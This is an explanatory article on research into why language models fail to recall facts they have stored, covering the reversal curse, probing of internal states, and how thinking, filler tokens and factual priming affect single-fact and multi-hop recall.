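Models do worse on facts that few documents mention, and researchers have usually blamed a lack of capacity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. In 10 of the 13 models, the recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not stored many of the rare facts.

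The 5-point gap in encoding between popular and rare facts looks small partly because the rate for popular facts, 99.5%, is so close to the maximum. A rare fact was 11 times as likely as a popular one to be missing from Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2.3 times as likely to be encoded and not directly recalled. Still, the larger limit is the one that causes more errors. Of every 100 rare facts, the model failed to encode about 5 and encoded about 35 that it could not directly recall.

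"Rare" is relative here, because even the subject of a little-visited Wikipedia page is probably better represented in training data than the barely cited computer scientists Li asked about.

### Questions asked backwards

Many of the recall failures come from the reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this weakness in *The Reversal Curse* (2023).

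In "The Reversal Curse", researchers trained GPT-3 further on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time. Given the name, it produced the right description 0.1% of the time. When the training statements put the name first, the model did just as badly at producing the name from the description. Rewording each statement 30 times didn't help, and neither did a larger training set or a different family of models. Yet a model could reverse a statement that was in its prompt.

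Berglund and colleagues saw something similar in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child of a parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models trained on "A is B" learn the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. If training stored only a link from A to B, they reason, reversed questions should be harder in any format. But when the models could choose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

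In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already tested another explanation for the multiple-choice results. They trained several small chat models on invented facts, some with the name first and some with the description first. After name-first training, the models almost never produced a name from its description, but they picked the right name out of four 65–78% of the time. This resembles what Calderon and colleagues found. After description-first training, however, the models produced the name 85–94% of the time when asked an open question but did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions.

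Lin and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to start recall from names. A model that sees four names can recall what it learned about each person and check which one fits the description. This works if the training text put the name before the description, and it doesn't require a link from description to name. When the researchers asked models to write down the relevant fact before answering, most of the facts started with a name. A model that answers a reversed multiple-choice question correctly may therefore be recalling facts in the order it learned them, with the options as cues.

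Two other findings suggest that the reverse link is often missing. Berglund and colleagues found that their trained models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. If the link were stored but hard to use, the correct name should have been at least slightly more probable. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. If changing the training text helps this much, the problem probably lies in what ordinary training stores in the weights.

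A model that can complete the passage about Love and Money has stored the fact that Bobby Paterson helped to form the band, but it may have no way to retrieve that fact from his name. It is reasonable to call this a failure of recall, though fixing it could take new training. The problem is much milder in leading models than in the early experiments, perhaps because real text often states a fact in both directions.

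### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks, both with a helpful passage in front of it. It counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions without the passage. These rules would produce a gap between encoding and knowing even if recall were no harder than completing a passage. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others, it would appear to encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, which is not far from GPT-5's actual results. The true effect is smaller because real results are less independent: a model that can answer one question about a fact is more likely to answer another.

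The published figures allow a rough correction. GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when it had to answer all four questions correctly, but 83% when only the two direct questions counted. Leaving out the reverse questions therefore removes about half of its direct recall failures. It failed in both directions on only about 8% of the facts it had encoded.

Without the passage, GPT-5 could not reliably produce 17% of encoded facts, even when the question ran in the same direction. This is a fairer estimate of how often it fails to recall encoded facts when answering without thinking. These failures still outnumber the facts it had not encoded by more than three to one.

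When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from half the answers to 99%, encoding stayed near its maximum in the leading models and recall failures became more important. Reversed questions remained harder when they included facts that models had not encoded, and when they compared people only with people and places only with places. Wording made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. These checks make it unlikely that the pass mark or the phrasing created the gap, but they don't remove the advantage of needing one success rather than four.

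#### Guesses and half-stored facts

The passages average 116 words, and a model might guess an answer from them without having stored it. The researchers tried to prevent this by having Gemini reject answers that were too predictable, such as the country in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa". Only 36% of the candidate answers survived a further round of checks. The smallest Gemma model encoded just 14% of the facts, so a weak model apparently can't guess many answers from the passages, though a stronger one might guess more. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would measure this directly, because it could only get those answers by guessing or inferring them.

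A model might also combine a partial memory with a guess. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes facts missing from a model's memory from facts stored too imprecisely to recall correctly. Two bits of stored information are enough to identify the right bassist if a passage narrows the possibilities to four, but they help little when a bare question leaves 500. A fact stored this imprecisely could pass the encoding test and then be counted as a recall failure, even though the model needs to store it better.

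Half-stored facts can't explain most of the direct recall failures in the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each corrected more than half of these failures by thinking, so their weights must have held enough information to find the answers. The causes of the remaining failures are less clear, and half-stored facts may well explain some of them.

It is also uncertain what the models saw in training. *LUMOS* (2026) objects that studies of this kind rarely check this, whether they examine a model's answers or its internal states. Outsiders can't check it for the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, because the developers don't publish the training data. It is an assumption that the passages resemble the text the models learned from, though a safe one for most of Wikipedia.

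#### Grading and scope

Some apparent memory failures are only formatting problems. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before further training but incorrectly afterwards, according to a program that required an exact match. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer had the wrong format or too many words, and adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers. Calderon and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having a model judge whether each answer was right in substance. GPT-5 regraded a sample of the answers and agreed with their main grader 98.2% of the time.

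The restriction to Wikipedia is a more important limitation. The researchers say their findings may not hold for other sources, so it is unclear whether they apply to the specialist knowledge that Artificial Analysis tests. WikiProfile is also limited to questions about a single fact with one clear answer.

### A cue of one token

No independent group seems to have rerun WikiProfile, but *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) tested a similar idea on other questions. It gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it, an idea borrowed from studies of people who can't find a word until they hear its first sound. For answers at least two tokens long, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three English question sets. Random first tokens made the models less accurate.

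A cue like this can help a model guess. If someone asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and says its name starts with P, Paris is an easy guess. The researchers therefore paired questions that called for the same type of answer, and tested each question with the correct first token for its own answer and with the one for its partner's. The model had given the two tokens about equal probability beforehand, and neither had been among its top choices. The four models tested this way continued the correct start with more confidence in 60–67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from knowledge the model already had, but a preference this modest also suggests that guessing explains a good part of it.

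The effect of model size fits Calderon and colleagues' account less well than Sok and colleagues suggest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected 40–50% of errors in all models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters, except the three weakest. If growing models store more facts faster than they get better at recalling them, recoverable errors should make up a growing share of all errors, but that share didn't grow.

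The models were also poor at finding the right start on their own. The researchers had one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, try 36 possible first characters and keep the answer it was most confident in. The correct answer was among the candidates for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong answer, so the search helped little.

### Evidence from inside the models

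Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for facts in its internal states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked in *Inside-Out* whether those states contain more knowledge than the model expresses. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing.

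The researchers measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and counting how often a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. Some methods used only the model's output, such as the probability that it would generate an answer, or the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another method used the model's internal states, which the researchers fed to a probe, a simple classifier they trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

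One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of the pairs, the probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

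The models could apparently recognise many correct answers that they almost never produced. Across the three models, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best method based on output, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing among the sampled answers with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

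Similar evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found that probes identified the right option more often than the models did. But they trained the probes separately for each set of questions, so a probe could have learned something about how correct options in that set tend to look.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026) that much of this knowledge isn't really hidden. They asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe could distinguish valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" scored 0.89, so the model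 ranked the conclusions fairly well but was heavily biased towards yes. Correcting that bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had almost no advantage.

This objection doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues' result. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and simple mazes, not facts. Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with the models' output probabilities. They also ranked different answers to the same question, so a general bias toward yes would raise every answer's score and leave the ranking mostly unchanged.

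A more serious limitation is that the probe, like a multiple-choice question, supplies the answer. A model that reads "Volvo Buses" may recall what that company makes, which could be enough to recognise the match. As with the reversal curse, the model may store the fact but be unable to retrieve it reliably from the question. The probe shows that some of these models' errors were not due to a missing fact, but better sampling alone may not recover the answers.

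## Why thinking first helps a model recall a single fact

Thinking first can help a model recall a single fact, even though the question gives it nothing to work out and thinking can't add a missing fact to its weights. Asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 when it had to respond at once and 2018, the correct year, when it could think first. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) reports this case and traces the benefit both to the extra computation that thinking provides and to the related facts it brings up, which lead the model to the right one.

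In the WikiProfile tests, Calderon and colleagues found that when models trained to think did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. If thinking mainly gave models more chances to guess, it should have helped about as much with the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, whereas guessing would have made them less so.

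The contrast between encoded and missing facts is probably somewhat exaggerated. A model might have failed only one of the four questions about an encoded fact, but it usually failed several about a missing one, so thinking had more answers to fix. The leading models also had few missing facts to recover, with about 40 of the 2,150 for Gemini 3 Pro. The contrast also doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to derive the answer. Calderon and colleagues prefer recall as the explanation because their questions need no derivation.

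Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare encoded facts and 11 points for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Prompting an ordinary model to think helped less. Gemma 3 27B recovered only about a fifth of the encoded facts it could not recall directly.

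### The same weights with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models that can run with or without thinking: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. The stored facts are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from how the model uses them. Each model answered two sets of 1,000 questions without searching. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult questions on subjects from science to television. EntityQuestions builds its questions from templates, and the researchers chose four templates whose answers are hard to guess, such as who wrote a given book or who is married to a given person.

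The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question with and without thinking and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that is right one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@20 of about 64%. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, often by more at large k, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. This suggests that thinking does more than make a model settle on answers it was already fairly likely to give, because otherwise the same model without thinking would catch up after enough attempts.

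A high pass@100 is weak evidence of knowledge when the answer is a year, because a hundred varied guesses will often include the right year. But accuracy on single answers also rose, and a model is unlikely to guess the correct author or spouse by chance.

Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more with SimpleQA-Verified questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, as it might if it also worked by breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the questions in the benchmark need only one fact, and there were too few of the labelled ones to rule out a modest difference.

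### Computation without content

Thinking gives a model extra passes through its layers, whatever the text means. To test whether these passes help on their own, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then answered as if it had written this text itself. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

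To test whether the model simply performs better in thinking mode, perhaps because more of its training took place in that mode, the researchers added a control in which the phrase appeared only once. The two versions used the same mode and differed only in length, and the long one did better. In its original thinking in the Pennington case, the model only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 when given the repeated phrase, but answered incorrectly when given the single phrase.

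On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then shrank at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. One possible reason is that thousands of repetitions of the same phrase are unlike anything the model saw in training.

Meaningless filler text never fully matched real thinking, but it came close on single answers. With its own thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same questions, so filler produced roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement. Some of filler's share came from the switch to thinking mode.

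*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler also helped several open models, including on problems that require recalling one fact as an intermediate step. However, a large Qwen3 model gained only slightly on one task and not at all on another. The filler had to come between the question and the answer. A model can't use filler placed before a question to work on it, because each position in the text draws only on earlier ones.

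Experiments on small models suggest what the extra passes might change. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a model invented capitals in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model could complete nearly all of these, but failed every time when the request was a list entry ending in a colon. When the researchers replaced a single internal state, the one just before the answer, with the state that the familiar sentence produced, accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request made no difference.

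Recall failed here because the model's internal state was wrong when it answered. Thinking changes that state, whether or not the text means anything, and this may be how filler works. But Jang and colleagues didn't test thinking, and their main model had only 410 million parameters and was trained on each capital in just one kind of sentence. Leading models have probably been trained on most facts in many wordings, which may be why a question's wording made no detectable difference on WikiProfile.

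### The tenth king of Nepal

When Gemini 2.5 Flash thinks about a simple factual question, it lists possible answers, describes searches it would make and mentions related facts, but seldom writes anything like a proof. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts make the answer easier to recall, much as thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier for a person to remember. They call this factual priming.

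To test whether the facts a model states while thinking help it answer, researchers had another model extract those facts. They removed any that only repeated the question or that gave either the correct answer or the model's final answer. Then they turned thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. This list recovered most of the improvement from thinking. A meaningless text of the same length did considerably worse, so the extra computation can't explain the result. When the researchers instead replaced the model's thinking with the list, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it had with its full thinking, using far less text.

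The filter allowed a statement in the list to mention the answer if it didn't connect the answer with the question, so the mention could still act as a hint. A stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer reduced the benefit, but the facts still worked better than the meaningless text.

In one example, researchers asked a model for the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the tenth king from the list and gave the model the other nine with thinking turned off. It again named Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes the first nine kings as a warm-up for the tenth.

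But the list also makes the question easier. A model that has already listed nine kings only needs to know who followed the ninth, which histories of Nepal probably mention more often than which king was the tenth. Counting through a list to find the tenth king is a simple inference, so this example is a less pure case of priming than a question about an author or a record label, where the model can't find the answer by counting through related facts.

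Even so, thinking mostly improves recall in these experiments. It raises r (recall) in the formula from the first section and leaves s (inference) largely untested, so a higher score with thinking doesn't prove that a model has inferred anything. The gain does support the view that use is the larger limit, because the model answers more questions with the same weights. But it also gives some support to those who doubt that storage and use can be separated, because listing the kings in order is a method of remembering that the model must have learned in training.

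### When the thinking contains false facts

The related facts come from the same memory that failed to supply the answer, and some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact in its thinking separately, this time with web search, for 100 attempts at each question. They excluded attempts that contained no facts or contained facts that the search couldn't confirm or refute. On SimpleQA-Verified, attempts with only true facts produced a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for attempts with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

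Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, even if neither caused the other. The researchers therefore compared attempts with and without false facts at the same question, using only questions with at least ten attempts of each kind. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1.

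This evidence is weaker than it appears. Each success rate is an estimate, sometimes from as few as ten attempts, and noise in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. The comparison also doesn't show that a false fact causes the wrong answer, since a bad initial guess may produce both. Researchers could test this directly by planting a false fact in otherwise accurate thinking.

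A model that states a false fact in its thinking may still have stored the true one. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) turned false statements from models' thinking into separate questions and found that the models could often answer them correctly. Thinking evidently can make some facts harder to recall, even though it makes others easier.

Gekhman and colleagues also simulated keeping only the better attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, keeping attempts that mentioned any facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping those with only true facts raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the stricter rule raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%. The method is not very practical, because a system that can check every fact with a web search could look up the answer instead. But the results suggest that developers could improve recall by training models to think more accurately.

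### More thinking and newer models

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) mainly tested whether a model that already thinks should think for longer, so their results don't contradict the findings above in the way their title seems to: *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They also compared models with thinking on and off, using 800 questions from the original SimpleQA. The table gives percentages of all questions; the model did not answer the rest.

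| Model | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | Wrong without thinking | Wrong with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 |

GPT-5 clearly recalled more with thinking, which raised the share of attempted questions it got right from 45% to 74%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share barely changed, from 30% to 32%, and most of the model's gain came from attempting more questions. Zhao and colleagues had told both models to answer only when sure, so thinking affected how often they answered as well as how much they recalled.

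Thinking for longer brought little further improvement in most of the 14 models. One model, o4-mini, wrote more than eight times as much without becoming more accurate. Several models gave more wrong answers, mainly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and expressed fair confidence in that year, which was wrong.

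Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with a result from information theory. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and R its final response. If the model uses no outside source, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M),

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. However long the model thinks, its response can't contain more information about the answer than its weights do. If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of an error is at least

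1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m.

For a founding year with 500 possible values, a model with no information about the year must be wrong at least 89% of the time. With four bits of information, it must be wrong at least 44% of the time. The theorem gives only these minimums, and a model's actual error rate may be higher. A model may store all nine bits it needs and still fail to recall the year, and in that case thinking can help.

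In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources and found no comparison that established, under matched conditions, that making models better at reasoning makes them less reliable about facts. It would therefore be premature to conclude that it does.

Gekhman and colleagues tested filler and priming only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and nobody seems to have repeated the priming experiment on a newer one. In a later comparison of thinking on and off, Li tested 30 pairs on obscure facts, including models released in 2026. Thinking improved accuracy in 18 of them. The average gain was 2.3 points, but results ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li attributes many of the losses to models declining more questions when they think.

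The gains were largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the rarest, as one would expect if thinking can recover only what a model has stored. How obscure a fact can be before thinking stops helping depends on the model. For example, on the second most obscure of Li's seven levels, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of questions correctly without thinking and 46.4% with it.

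## Can models combine facts that they know?

When models have to answer immediately, they often fail to combine two facts that they can state separately. Writing out the steps prevents nearly all of these failures, and the newest models need to do this less than older ones did.

To answer the question "Who married the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model must recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Lennon married Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop, so this is a two-hop question. If the model answers without first writing out any steps, it is using latent reasoning, which means inference inside the network.

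Two-hop questions help separate use from storage because researchers can test each fact on its own first. If a model correctly answers who performed "Imagine" and whom Lennon married but gets the combined question wrong, it has encoded both facts and can recall them when asked. In the formula from the first section, e and r are then close to 1, and the failure lowers s, the share of inferences that the model gets right. The separation isn't perfect, because the combined question never mentions Lennon. The model has to recall his marriage in the middle of a computation, which may be harder than recalling it when asked about him by name.

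In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts. They found a significant gap in several models, according to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). Counts from *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show that GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, failed 56% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts and 81% of the four-hop questions for which it knew all four. For the later Llama 3 8B, the figures were 41% and 59%.

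Such figures can overstate how well models combine facts. A model trained on many articles that mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono may produce her name without recalling Lennon. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) that 85% of the questions Press and colleagues used were open to this kind of shortcut, because the person in the question appeared alongside the answer somewhere in a public training corpus.

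### Why the second lookup fails

A model's layers run in a fixed order, and facts seem to sit mainly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the layers that supply Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" are around layer 20, and the ones that supply his wife are around layer 10. By the time the model finds Lennon, it has passed layer 10 and can't go back within the same pass. It needs to find him early enough for later layers to look up his wife.

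*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found that the models it examined had often worked out the middle answer to a two-step question, but their later layers didn't use it. Copying an internal state from a late layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model another chance to look up the second fact, improved its answers.

Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to show that timing can't be the whole explanation. They further trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings of each. For 450 chains, the training also included the combined question, such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For another 243 chains, the models saw only the separate facts.

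The models learned the separate facts well and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they didn't write out the steps, they did no better than chance on the 243 chains. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct city was no more probable as an answer than a randomly chosen one.

If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be near 50% if order were the only problem. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 on the marriages and only the layers above them on the birthplaces, but the model still could not combine the facts.

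The researchers suspected a mismatch between two internal forms of the same name. When a model learns whom Russ married, it learns to produce an internal state that makes "Hay" the next word. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the state produced by reading "Hay". The first state may be useless for looking up Hay's birthplace. Writing "Hay" down solves the problem because the model then reads the name like any other word.

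*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model could learn two facts and still fail to combine them. The researchers trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with 273,600 examples that combined two facts. They left 2,000 of the facts out of all the combined examples, so the model learned these only singly. The model eventually managed new combinations if it had practised combining the second fact, but it stayed near chance, however long it trained, if it had learned the second fact only singly.

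The model was poor at combining these facts because its upper layers had never needed to look them up. When a question required only one fact, the lower layers found the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into output. Zhang and colleagues then gave the upper layers extra training on the neglected facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The model became much better at combining those facts, although it still saw no examples that combined them.

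*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure in models trained on facts about 100,000 invented people. For people in a held-out group, a model could almost never give the birthday of a person's friend, even when it could name the friend and give the friend's birthday when asked separately.

Models may not answer questions that require longer chains of facts by looking up one fact after another. Liu and colleagues took internal states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, inserted them into another prompt and checked which names the models then produced. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer could be read from an internal state at about layer 4 on average, slightly before the first of the intermediate answers. Liu and colleagues propose that the wording of the question makes likely answers available early and that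 later layers select among them, which would make the process closer to an informed guess than to a chain of lookups. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, so a chain of lookups still fits those.

### Facts that the model has met together

Models do better when the two facts appear together. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts about Russ and Hay in the same training document, Llama 3 could, without writing out the steps, answer some questions that required both. It could also answer some when the prompt contained both facts along with facts about ten other couples.

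The researchers then tested questions that required combining an invented fact with a real one. They taught Llama 3, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it could be expected to answer at most about 65% of the combined questions. Without writing out intermediate steps, it answered around 20%, which means it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

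No document could have linked the fictional woman to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the facts itself. Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests a reason. Ordinary text often refers to Scala indirectly, so pre-training may have taught the upper layers to look up facts about Scala from an internal state. Neither a few weeks of extra training on an invented town nor a few thousand sentences about it would do that.

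Yang and colleagues tested whether models can combine real facts that they have probably never seen together. Their test, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a particular person was born. They kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. For each model, they counted only questions for which it knew both facts. They also excluded questions it could answer with the subject removed, since it might be guessing.

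The results depended heavily on the middle answer. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o succeeded 84.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, they succeeded only 5.7% and 6.7% of the time.

Yang and colleagues suggest that training text connects facts through countries more often than through years. Writers often mention the capital or currency of the country where someone lives, but seldom mention who won a prize in the year someone was born. The middle answer also appeared more often inside a smaller model, Mistral 7B, when it was a country. This fits both the timing problem and the mismatch, because a model has to find the middle answer before it can use it.

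Questions about years make up 96% of the test, so GPT-4o's overall score of 7.6% mostly reflects how it did on those. Only 166 questions have a country in the middle, because most such questions failed the check for shortcuts. A different mix of questions would have given a very different average, so neither 7.6% nor 80% is a good estimate of how well models combine facts in general.

The clearest evidence that models can learn to combine facts during ordinary pre-training comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers published all its training text in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered only 13 of them correctly at any stage, and for 12 of those it learned the separate facts before it could combine them. The subject and the answer had never appeared together in its training text.

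### Newer models and filler tokens

Models released since then do much better. In a test from early 2026, each question links facts through a number, such as which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. A three-hop question might go from a number to a US state and then to the state's motto. Leading models know the individual facts, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

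The table gives the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without thinking. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. GPT-4's score is its best under any of the prompts used, which included repeating the question.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best prompt) | – | 9.7 | – | 3.9 |
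| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

Gemini 3 Pro's results are a little uncertain because Google doesn't let users turn its thinking off. The test got around this by starting the model's answer for it and marking any response that contained thinking as wrong. Some hidden thinking could have gone undetected, though the model's failure on four-hop questions makes that less likely.

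Filler accounted for 14 of Gemini's 60 points on two-hop questions and 16 of its 34 on three-hop questions. Repeating the question helped about as much. The extra computation helps, as it does with single facts, but it hardly lengthens the longest chain of steps in a pass. Filler instead gives the model more places to do lookups in parallel, which perhaps raises the chance that one lookup finds the middle answer early enough to use it in the next.

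A limit on the number of steps would also explain the results on longer chains. Gemini's score with filler fell from 60% to 34% when the questions needed a third hop. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance, whereas Gemini would have scored about 19% if the fourth hop had reduced its score by the same proportion as the third.

Models are much better at recalling several facts at once than at recalling one that depends on another. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two stored numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, 85.7% of the time. On similar questions where it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it succeeded only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. Both models can name an element from its atomic number, but here they had to finish the sum before they could look up the name.

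#### The same chains with the facts in the prompt

Another version of the test put all the facts in the prompt, such as a table of years and winners for a question about the Nobel Prize in Physics. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions without thinking. Without the tables, it had done worse than Opus 4, which correctly answered 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop questions.

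Opus 4.5 can therefore follow a chain of three steps without writing them out. It has also stored the facts, since it answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly. It mainly has difficulty recalling a fact from its weights partway through, when the cue for that fact is a result it has just computed.

The tables may make the task easier in other ways. A model can follow them by matching text, without knowing anything about physicists. The layer-order problem also nearly disappears, because many layers can read from the prompt, whereas a fact in the weights may be available only in a few. The comparison shows that following a chain isn't the main difficulty, but not whether the recall fails because of timing, the form of the middle answer or something else.

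This kind of two-hop failure could count under either r or s in the formula. In both cases, Opus 4.5 was limited by how it used its knowledge, and storing more facts would not have helped it with these questions.

### How much written steps help

On SOCRATES questions where GPT-4o knew both facts, its success rate rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps. The large difference between countries and years mostly disappeared. On the newer test, Opus 4.5 with thinking answered 96.8% of all questions correctly and more than 95% of those with four hops.

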